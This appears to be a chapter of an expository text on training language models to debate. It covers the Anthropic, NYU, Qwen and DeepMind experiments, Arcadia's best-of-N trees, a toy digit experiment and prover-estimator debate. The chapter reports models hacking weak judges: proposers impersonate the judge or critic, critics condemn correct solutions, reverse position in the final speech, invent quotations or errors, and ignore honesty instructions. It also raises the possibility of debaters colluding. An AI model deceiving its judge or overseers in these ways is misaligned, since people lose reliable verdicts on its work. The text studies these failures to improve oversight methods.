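For tasks like the programming problems, a developer can reasonably save money by asking for one critique and no rebuttals. To test whether longer debates help, an experimenter would need questions that no single objection can settle, and the formal work is the obvious place to look for them.

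## What goes wrong, and right, when models are trained to win debates?

Few groups have published results from training language models to debate, rather than only prompting them. The first attempts measured the judge's accuracy, and researchers did not report how the training affects the answers themselves until 2026.

### Early attempts at Anthropic and NYU

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 on the hidden-story task. The same model wrote an argument for each of two answers. The more strongly the judge preferred one answer, the more the training reinforced the argument for it and discouraged the other argument. Neither side saw the other's argument, because earlier debaters at Anthropic had often failed to engage with their opponents.

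Judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. However, Radhakrishnan was also training the judge, using the correct answers. Each accuracy figure averages over the same range of weaker and stronger debaters, so the increase shows that the judge improved. The debaters' skill had no strong effect on accuracy, which Radhakrishnan thought was probably due to the limits of the models then available.

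Researchers at NYU kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. In an early update, the NYU Alignment Research Group reported that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but it found the same effect in baselines where each side had learned to argue without an opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for debates with two speeches per side. Their calibrated judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. At each turn in training, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the algorithm shifted the model towards the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

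After the models were trained to win debates, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than before, although the reward never depended on which answer was correct. A consultant trained in the same way became more persuasive without making the judge any more accurate.

The baselines suggest that most of debate's advantage came from giving the judge two sides to compare. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. Averaging its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72%, and letting it read both consultants together raised it to 75%. With debate, in which each side could also answer the other, it was right 77% of the time. The judge was just as accurate when each side gave only one speech, with no room for rebuttal, as it was in longer debates.

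Debate training also nearly doubled the number of words that debaters quoted from the story, while trained consultants tended to quote less. The debaters' skill carried over to a judge they had never trained with. Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates before the training judge with win rates before an unmodified GPT-4o, and found a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, who seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge. This was an early sign that an opponent can limit judge hacking. But both groups of researchers assigned the debaters their answers, so neither could test whether debate training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

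### A critic that condemned correct solutions

In 2026, a small team tested this on competition mathematics. It trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both proposer and critic, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the shorter debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. The longer debate added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic. The team compared both formats with training a proposer without a critic, and with training on the answer key (RLVR), which it expected to be the upper bound on performance.

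The team showed one run of each, all from a single random seed. Proposer accuracy rose in every run, and both kinds of debate finished above the lone proposer and below RLVR. When Qwen itself was the judge, the runs were too close to tell apart. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, so a critic could add little.

By proposer accuracy alone, the Qwen experiment was a modest success, but the weak judge got worse. After about 50 training steps of the longer debate, it began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by insisting that a complete answer did not meet the standard of a proof. In the longer debate, it also learned a strategy the researchers called "back-stab", in which it first said the solution looked correct, then called it wrong in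 the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also got worse, but more slowly and less severely.

Solutions kept improving even though the judge was rejecting good ones, probably because the training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each relative to the group's average. If the judge accepts one correct solution in ten and no wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average than wrong ones, so the model learns to write more of them.

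The researchers blamed the rules of the debate. A critic gains only by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, so it has no reason to be honest about a correct one. The critic also speaks last, so the proposer cannot refute a lie in the critic's final speech. The researchers suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They were unsure whether these changes would produce a sound protocol or whether the critic would find subtler tricks.

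A theorist reading the rules might have predicted that having the last word would cause trouble, but probably not that the solutions would improve anyway. The accuracy result is weak evidence for debate because the team also put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's. The evidence for judge hacking is stronger because the hacking appeared with both judges.

### DeepMind's larger experiment

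Kenton and colleagues published a more extensive study in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. Working alone, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, as might happen when a developer uses an older model to train a new one.

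In the main version, the proposer writes a solution and the critic writes one critique, both after reasoning in private. The judge's votes on the final answer then split the reward, giving r to the proposer and 1 − r to the critic. The baseline is the same game without the critic, and RLVR again shows roughly how well training could go with perfect verdicts.

The researchers defined reward hacking as a decline in the quality of the judge's verdicts during training. Since plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts, about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong:

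MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, for a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.61. Later, the proposer has learned to sound convincing, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 84% to 72%, but its MCC drops to 0.20. The approval rate rises from 72% to 96%, so a developer watching only the reward would think training was going well.

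The baseline followed this pattern: its reward rose while the judge's MCC steadily fell, and accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a starker case with Qwen3 models trained on simpler mathematics problems against a judge, without a critic. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

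When Kenton and colleagues added a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

### Recovering 45% of the gap

Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the answer key. The paper's claim that debate recovered about 45% of the gap compares the first improvement with the largest one available:

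(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

So recovering 45% of the gap means a gain of about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure also comes from a single run. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, it would have recovered only about 23% of the gap.

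Comparing peaks favors the baseline, however, because a developer needs the answer key to know when accuracy has peaked. Someone training a model to write the water report would have no answer key, and without a critic might keep training long after the reports had started to get worse. With debate, stopping late would do little harm. The researchers consider this more important in practice than the two points, and they are probably right.

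Debate took longer to reach its peak. Half of each batch went to training the critic, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. The DeepMind team also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared in self-play by matching proposers against critics from earlier and later points in training. Both roles improved early, changed little after about 40% of the run, and showed no clear cycles. This is some evidence on whether training reaches an equilibrium, which the theorems mostly leave open, but it doesn't prove that this run reached one.

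Models trained on the answer key earned much more reward on familiar problems than on new ones, while the gap was much smaller for models trained on a judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this may be because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model that learns a trick to exploit the judge on a few problems could soon use it on all the others.

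### What the players learned to do

The researchers also read transcripts, partly with automated help, to see how the players were winning. The table lists the main tricks the players used in DeepMind's runs and the Qwen experiment.

| Learned behaviour | Player and set-up | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting text that impersonates the judge or the critic | DeepMind proposer with no critic | Present in about 90% of solutions after 30% of training and almost all by 60% |
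| Writing very long critiques | DeepMind critic with no word limit | The critic won almost every debate, and proposer accuracy collapsed |
| Quibbling over wording, such as whether a number must be real | DeepMind critic with the standard judge | Won a few votes but rarely a majority |
| Inventing quotations and claiming that the proposer misread the question | DeepMind critic with a weakened judge | Easily swayed the judge |
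| Using capitals, bold type and accusations in the rebuttal | DeepMind proposer with a weakened judge | The judge still looked at the mathematics |
| Condemning correct solutions in emotive language | Qwen critic | The judge rejected more and more correct solutions |
| Agreeing at first, then reversing in the last speech | Qwen critic in the longer debate | The proposer had no chance to reply |

The baseline proposer also relied on an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed the problem itself was flawed. As training went on, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it repeated the proposer's steps without questioning them. With a critic, the same judge kept working through solutions step by step.

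Successful training required a word limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without one, critiques kept getting longer because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers then asked for at most 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits prevented the collapse. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

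Instructing the critic to be honest had little effect later in training. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as "a direct failure of your role". The critic often conceded early in training, but later it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to present the strongest case against the solution.

Kenton and colleagues do not regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whether or not it is true. On this view, harsh criticism forces the proposer to write solutions that can withstand it. That seems reasonable as long as correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones. If the critic wins every debate, all solutions receive the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from. The researchers admit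 that the critic's bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws fell short of their ideal.

These failures are good evidence for the experimenters' premise that what matters most is how real judges and training behave, since bold type and length would not sway an ideal judge. The 150-word limit, however, was kept simply because it raised the score. The results don't show that it would restrain a more skilful critic, who might sway a judge in one paragraph when this one needed several pages.

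A word limit also restricts honest criticism. In the water example, a critic can point out in 150 words that the trial on page 61 used less acidic water, but may need more to explain a subtle error in the chemistry to someone who has never studied it.

In a separate test, the researchers froze the proposer and used the answer key to train only the critic. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. So the model had the knowledge a critic needs but could not easily convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that its first impression may be too hard to change. In standard debate, the critic has the simpler job of attacking every solution.

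### A third turn for a weaker judge

Rebuttals had added almost nothing with prompted models, but in training their value depended on the judge. The DeepMind team weakened its judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The team then compared three versions of the game: no critic, one critique, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

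The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) held up best with the rebuttal and worst with no critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced almost the same proposer accuracy as the standard judge did without one. The standard judge gained nothing from the rebuttal, probably because its verdicts were already holding up without it.

This fits the original idea that debate should help most when the judge cannot find the answer alone. But the transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic was mostly bluffing and the proposer replied with capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues still saw the judge pay more attention to mathematical detail after the third turn, and they call the result "a tentative positive update" for adding turns. Arnesen and colleagues had found no benefit from more turns, but their debates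 depended mainly on quotations from a story, which a debater could supply in a single speech.

### Players with instructions to mislead

In one set of runs, the DeepMind team also started training with a prompt that told the proposer to give a wrong answer. At first it did, with unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and sometimes it wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training gradually overrode the prompt. Accuracy started much lower than with the ordinary prompt but reached about the same peak, and the proposer's behaviour became indistinguishable from that of one with normal instructions.

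The recovery also happened without a critic, so it is not specific to debate. Apparently, a model that can solve the problem wins the judge's votes more easily by solving it than by defending a wrong answer. As before, debate's advantage was a higher peak and a judge that stayed reliable for longer.

The team also told some critics to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. These critics invented arithmetic errors, and kept doing so during training because it worked. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's solutions improved about as much as they did with an ordinary critic.

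Kenton and colleagues describe the prompts as a relatively mild test, because a model's own learned aims may be harder to displace than an instruction. Debate also depends on both players trying to win, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. The researchers plan to start debate training before a model is inclined to do this, but none of these runs tests what would happen if they started too late.

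### Cheaper alternatives and their failures

The critic deserves less credit if something simpler could have protected the judge. The DeepMind team tried two simpler methods that used only a proposer. In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The team hoped that a correct solution would expose a wrong one, but the proposer hacked this set-up faster than it hacked the ordinary baseline, because the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly, perhaps because the formatting rules interfered with the model's mathematics.

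Some forms of debate also failed. In preliminary runs, debate that allowed draws or used a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, however, selected the best of many samples instead of training, and found that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimised one. The disagreement matters because part of the appeal of self-play is that the opponent keeps improving.

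The DeepMind study's main limitation is that it used only mathematics problems with one correct answer. This let the researchers measure hacking, but debate is meant for tasks like the water report, where a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. Mathematics may also have made the judge's job harder in one respect, because the verdict depended only on the final answer. A critic might find a real flaw in the reasoning, but a flawed argument can still reach the right number. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues want to move to less clear-cut tasks next, possibly replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training.

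The judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models, so they share much of their design and training. The experiment is therefore a good comparison if developers use each generation of models to train the next, as the researchers expect, but it is less like a person supervising a superhuman system. The researchers say they do not fully understand why debate protects the judge, or why accuracy levels off below that achieved with the answer key.

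### Why the two experiments disagree on judge hacking

DeepMind reported that debate reduces judge hacking, but in the Qwen experiment debate produced it. The results differ partly because different players did the hacking. DeepMind's lone proposer learned to fool the judge, and adding a critic largely stopped it. In the Qwen experiment, the lone proposer's accuracy was still rising when the run ended, so debate had no collapse in accuracy to prevent, and the visible hacking came from the critic. DeepMind's critics also hacked the judge until the researchers limited how much they could write. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

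They attribute much of the difference to task difficulty. Qwen could solve and assess most of its problems before training, and they think this is why the team capped its reasoning at 768 tokens (words or parts of words). A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so bluffing is often its only way to win. On DeepMind's harder problems, a quarter or more of the solutions were wrong even at the peak, so a critic could often win with a valid objection.

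The models and their length limits also differed. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and was easily swayed by strong language. DeepMind's critics also turned to bluffing when their judge was weaker, which suggests that the judge's ability matters a good deal. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per speech, several times DeepMind's largest limit. Speaking last probably matters less on its own than the Qwen team thought, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main version and the judge's verdicts held up.

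Carro and colleagues, who were involved in neither experiment, take the two results to mean that debate is a promising way to train models, but that exploitation of the judge is still an open problem. That seems fair, but both experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model of 2025. The strongest current models would have little room to improve on competition mathematics, so repeating either study with them would require harder problems.

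The two experiments differed in task, judge and length limit, so nobody yet knows which of these explains the different results. A useful test would repeat the Qwen runs with a 150-word limit on the critic and everything else unchanged. If the critic still learned to condemn every correct solution, the limit could not be what protected DeepMind's judge, and the next variable to test would be problem difficulty.

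## Can failures be found without paying for a full training run?

The case for experiments depends on the cost of each run, because it assumes that running a system exposes its faults quickly. The team behind the Qwen experiment estimated that its longer debate cost about $2.50 per training step, or $250 for 100 steps. Each step took 512 debates, partly because the algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. Running four versions of a protocol three times each would cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could cost ten times as much. Kenton and colleagues add that debate complicates the training software, and that giving the proposer and critic separate weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would double the memory needed.

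Researchers would therefore like to rule out bad protocols without training anything. The Qwen team described three kinds of experiment that attempt this.

### Scoring, sampling and rewriting prompts

The simplest experiment is to run debates between models that haven't been trained to debate, on questions with known answers, and measure how often the judge rewards the right side. Most studies of prompted models have done this. The results show which way training would first push the debaters, but not how they will behave hundreds of steps later. The Qwen team used such tests to improve its prompts until the proposer's reward tracked whether its solution was right, but the critic still learned to hack the judge once training began.

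Another approach is best-of-N, in which researchers sample many outputs from an untrained model and keep the ones the judge scores highest. Training also makes high-scoring outputs more common, so the selected ones give some idea of what a trained model would produce.

Researchers can also use prompt optimisation, which improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. A second model reads the first one's attempts and scores, then rewrites the instructions to raise the score. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) applied this to debate by evolving a population of written strategies through tournaments. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested it outside debate, on three tasks with faulty scoring. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimisation. In one task, the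 model had to list possible weaknesses in its own answer, and a grader that read the list marked the answer down for them. The optimised instructions often spelled out the exploit, which was to insist that everything was valid. A debate proposer has a similar incentive to hide weaknesses when the judge is weak.

However, in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, and the models writing the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting exploits until the researchers asked for them. The Qwen team tried a related method, in which debaters learn from earlier attempts placed in their prompts. The debaters began to reason openly about how to persuade the judge, but the team thought this looked different from what training would find. Prompt optimisation can therefore show that a judge has a weakness, but it predicts less reliably whether training will exploit it.

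### A tree of answers, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment has made the most thorough use of best-of-N in debate. Khan and colleagues had used it in 2024 to make debaters more persuasive, and measured how often the judge was right. Arcadia measured how often the proposer was right, and applied selection to both sides. For each question, the procedure was as follows:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
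2. The critic writes 50 critiques of every solution.
3. The proposer writes 20 rebuttals to every critique.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct after reading each exchange. The score is the probability it gives to answering "yes".
5. Working backwards, the researchers favour rebuttals that raise the score, critiques that lower it, and solutions that do well against those critiques.
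6. They check how often the favoured solutions are actually right.

A small example shows how selection can help or hurt. Suppose the proposer has written four solutions, two of them right, and the judge ranks them wrong, right, right, wrong, from best to worst. Best-of-4 means drawing four times from this pool, with repeats allowed, and keeping the highest-ranked solution drawn. If N is the size of the pool, n is the number of draws, and r is a solution's rank counting up from the worst, the chance of ending up with that solution is

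P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it.

| Position in the judge's ranking | Chance of selection | Without a critique | With a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 175/256 | Wrong | Right |
| Second | 65/256 | Right | Right |
| Third | 15/256 | Right | Wrong |
| Bottom | 1/256 | Wrong | Wrong |
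| **Chance of a right answer** | | **80/256, about 31%** | **240/256, about 94%** |

A solution picked at random is right half the time. Without a critique, the one this judge ranks highest out of ten is right only about 6% of the time, so selection makes the proposer worse. If a critique exposes the top solution and the judge moves it to the bottom, the same selection makes the proposer much better. A researcher who drew only two solutions would miss the problem, because best-of-2 without the critique is still right 50% of the time.

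The same formula applies to choosing critiques, except that lower scores rank higher. Suppose a critic is equally likely to produce either of two critiques of a solution, one that leaves the judge's score at 0.8 and one that leaves it at 0.2. With an ordinary critic, the solution's average score is 0.5. A best-of-2 critic uses the stronger critique three times out of four, so the average falls to 0.35. This improves the proposer's answers only if stronger critiques lower the scores of wrong solutions more than those of right ones.

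### What the tree costs

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters, each question's tree took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, plus about $3 for the judge. At that rate, Arcadia's 28 questions cost around $14,000, as much as 56 of the Qwen team's training runs.

The comparison is slightly unfair because Sonnet 4.6 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B. The researchers can also reuse the tree to change how strongly each side optimises without generating new text, or to try a different judge for a few dollars per question. But changing the critic's prompt means regenerating nearly everything. Longer debates soon become too expensive, since rebuttals already account for about 95% of the calls. Another round with 20 samples per rebuttal would add a million calls, or roughly $10,000 per question at the same average price.

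To save money, Arcadia turned off the debaters' private reasoning. A critic often announced a flaw, found that it was not one, and tried another. By the time it found a real mistake, the judge had reason to distrust the critic. The experiment may therefore underestimate what a critic can do.

### Fewer wrong answers, but no clear gain from a better critic

Arcadia used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved no more than 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. Results on 30 randomly chosen questions showed the same general trends.

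| Task | Selecting against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | The judge approves more solutions, but fewer are right | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rises by about 20 percentage points | Accuracy rises further | Accuracy rises further |
| Lean proofs | The proposer exploits the judge | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls, while the judge approves more proofs |

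The researchers also gave a lone proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but worse on Lean proofs. A developer working on proofs would therefore get more from giving the proposer more thinking tokens than from adding a critic.

The overall result was too uncertain to show whether optimising the critic by selecting stronger critiques helps, hurts or does nothing. Selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually because some critiques contained an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selection made the proposer less accurate.

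One of Arcadia's examples also shows that a critique may win even when its own calculation is wrong. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a small network. The winning critique gave the example of three points in a line, starting from the middle, and put the correct answer at 4 instead of the program's 6. The correct answer is 5, since the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The critique was therefore right that the program failed but wrong about the answer. The judge still gave the program zero probability of being correct, compared with 0.59 after a critique that found no error.

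### Where sampling and training part ways

There are good reasons to expect best-of-N to resemble training. In theory, best-of-N only changes how often the model produces outputs it could already produce, and so does reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares the two methods for image generators, also reviews evidence that training a language model makes a single attempt more likely to succeed but often does not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. If training mostly brings out existing abilities, sampling should reveal many of them.

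Arcadia also cites earlier work in which accuracy changed similarly with the judge's approval under both methods, although training went further along the curve. It therefore trusts the direction of its results more than the accuracy figures, and notes that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare behaviour. If a trick appears in one solution out of 10,000, there is about a 0.5% chance of seeing it in a sample of 50. Training can reinforce a weak version of the trick, then a slightly stronger one, until it becomes common. The rules of an experiment can also make a failure impossible. The Qwen critic learned to agree with a solution at first and attack it in its last speech. Arcadia's critic speaks only once and its prompt forbids it from conceding, so no amount of sampling would have revealed that strategy.

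Testing only moderate selection can also mislead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the scorer rates two rare, poor outputs highest. With no selection, average quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. By Wahi's formula, best-of-10 raises it to 0.67, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.29. A researcher who tested only up to best-of-10 would recommend a scoring method that fails under further optimisation. Arcadia's main results use best-of-10, and some of its curves with a critic had begun to bend downwards.

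Best-of-N also differs from training in that it treats each question separately. Arcadia acknowledges that the method cannot show whether a trick that fools the judge on one question would spread to the others during training.

Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, while training depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse in training than a less accurate one. For debate, this matters most when the critic wins almost every time. Suppose the judge gives two solutions a 2% and a 1% chance of being right. Arcadia's method can still pick the first. But if the judge casts eight yes-or-no votes, as in the DeepMind experiment, both solutions will usually get zero yes votes, and the proposer will learn nothing from the difference. Arcadia's method could miss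 the collapse that DeepMind saw when its critic had no word limit.

Arcadia calls success with best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for success in training, though it may not even be necessary. On some programming questions, the critic could barely work out a counterexample, or could not do so at all. Training might improve that skill, so a protocol could fail the best-of-N test and still succeed in training.

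### Does the critic need to improve?

Arcadia's result for fixed critics seems to contradict DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which debate with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic. Kenton and colleagues report those runs in one sentence, without curves or details of the critics, so the runs are fairly weak evidence.

The two results may be compatible because only DeepMind's proposer could adapt to the critic. It could keep changing its weights to exploit the fixed critic's blind spots, whereas Arcadia's proposer wrote all its solutions before selection began, so none were tailored to the critic's weaknesses. Arcadia suggests that optimising the critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one. If so, Arcadia's result applies to the beginning of training and DeepMind's to a later stage.

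Arcadia also gave its fixed critic an advantage by using extra critiques. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over all the critiques produced a large improvement, while picking the most damaging one added little except in programming debates with rebuttals. DeepMind's usual procedure samples only one critique for each attempted solution, so a good solution can lose because of one misleading attack. If the frozen-critic runs also used this procedure, sampling several critiques per solution might have made the frozen critic more useful.

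The experiments also differed in their tasks and judges. Arcadia's judge normally answered with one word, while DeepMind's reasoned before voting. Arcadia repeated its programming test with a reasoning judge and reached a similar conclusion about critics, so the difference in judges probably matters less. A more direct test would be to train a proposer on Arcadia's questions twice, once with a fixed critic and once with a critic that also trains, and see when the results diverge. Arcadia plans to compare its method with full training runs.

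### Perfect debaters in a toy experiment

A 2026 update of the handwritten-digit experiment also avoids training debaters, in this case by having a program search their possible moves. Each image is divided into 36 squares, and the judge, a classifier, sees four of them. The search lets both debaters play optimally or close to it, as the theorems assume. The researchers can also weaken the debaters by making them choose at random from their better moves. Only the judge needs training, and its neural network is tiny by modern standards.

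The researchers first used a judge trained on randomly chosen squares and kept it fixed. As a lone consultant became better at choosing squares to persuade this judge, the judge's accuracy fell by between 3 and 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Accuracy with debate stayed nearly level. DeepMind found much the same pattern in its far more expensive runs with a fixed judge.

The experiment also suggests that debate succeeded mainly because the opponent kept the first debater away from unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge. On one altered set of digits, the strongest consultant was right 72% of the time, and debate raised this to 93%. But averaging the fixed judge's output over every possible choice of four squares gave 95% without any debaters.

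The researchers then trained the judge on the evidence that debaters or consultants showed it. With ordinary digits and a judge that could see the proposed answer, consultancy was right 94.4% of the time and the best form of debate 94.1%. No form of debate clearly beat consultancy on the other images either. The researchers conclude that debate experiments should train the judge, because otherwise debate may look good only because it protects a judge that does not understand how the debaters chose the evidence. This is good advice for testing the theory, but a developer supervising a superhuman model would have no answer key for training the judge, so protecting an imperfect judge may still be the most useful thing debate can do.

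The judge's training task also mattered. In one version, the judge learned only to say whether the first debater's answer was correct. Its training error fell steadily, but most of the resulting debaters named the right digit about 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten. When nearly every proposed answer is false, a judge can do well by predicting that each one is false. In the successful versions, the judge had to identify the digit.

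The researchers also tested a version in which the debaters could agree. The second debater named a digit immediately after the first, and each tried to make its own digit look more likely than the other's. If the first answer was too strong to beat, the second debater copied it. They then tied no matter which squares they revealed, so neither had a reason to choose useful ones. When the judge could not see the proposed answers, it was right only about 58% of the time, slightly worse than with random squares.

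Forcing the debaters to disagree would prevent such ties, but the researchers advise against it because outside multiple-choice tests it is hard to tell whether two answers really differ. Instead, they had the second debater wait to name a digit until both sides had shown their evidence, and the judge's accuracy rose to between 81% and 88%. Early agreement did little harm when the judge could see the proposed answers, so the fix may matter less in practice, but the researchers did find a fault in the rules without training any debaters.

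### Short training runs

Some failures appear only in training, so researchers can also look for them in a small run. In the Qwen team's longer debate, the weak Llama judge began rejecting many more correct solutions after about 50 steps, which cost roughly $125. That is less than Arcadia spent on one question, although the Qwen team used a weaker model and easier problems.

When Kenton and colleagues trained a lone proposer on a fifth of the usual problems, the same pattern of reward hacking appeared sooner. Accuracy on new problems was also worse, so a small run may exaggerate how badly a full run would go. They did not report the same test with a critic. If the method works with one, a laboratory could use it to try out word limits and speaking orders before paying for a full run.

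## What happens when a protocol built from theory is run with real models?

The training experiments described so far used simple rules: one model defends an answer and another attacks it. Those rules offer no defence against obfuscated arguments, because the critic cannot attack a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Two researchers at Harvard have since tried to train language models to play this game, but the models learned very little.

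### Betting against the other side's probabilities

In this game the proposer is called the prover and the critic is called the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits its claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. (Strictly, it gives one for every combination of true and false subclaims.)
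4. A fixed rule works out what the new probabilities imply for the original claim. If the figure has moved the way the prover bet, the prover gains the difference on average. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses the difference.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two sides repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the prover's last bet pays out according to that verdict.

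The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds count more than earlier ones. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover in the water example recommends phosphate, although both models can predict that it will not work. The recommendation rests on ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, but neither model can identify which. The estimator gives the recommendation a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 90%. These figures are consistent because the estimator also gives a probability of 100% that exactly one subclaim is false.

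The prover can now pick any subclaim and bet that 90% is too low. If a person then judges that subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So the prover gains nothing on average from the obfuscated argument. Under the older rules, the critic would have had to find the false subclaim and would have missed it nine times out of ten. To gain under the new rules, the prover would need to know more about its subclaims than the estimator does. The proof rules this out by letting the estimator consult copies of the prover, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the total computation required is limited.

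### The stability assumption

An estimator can also give dishonest probabilities. Suppose phosphate does work, and all ten subclaims are true. The estimator can still give the recommendation a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, which makes it wrong by 100 percentage points about the recommendation but by only 10 about each subclaim. If the prover splits one of those subclaims into ten more, the estimator can give each of them 99% and be wrong by only one point, so very little of the error is left when a person gives a verdict.

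The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which means that small errors about the subclaims cannot make a large difference to the conclusion. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, then

chance that the conclusion comes out wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

Li and colleagues later used the same number, ρ, to measure an argument's sensitivity. The phosphate argument has a ρ of 10, because ten errors of 10 points are enough to overturn it completely.

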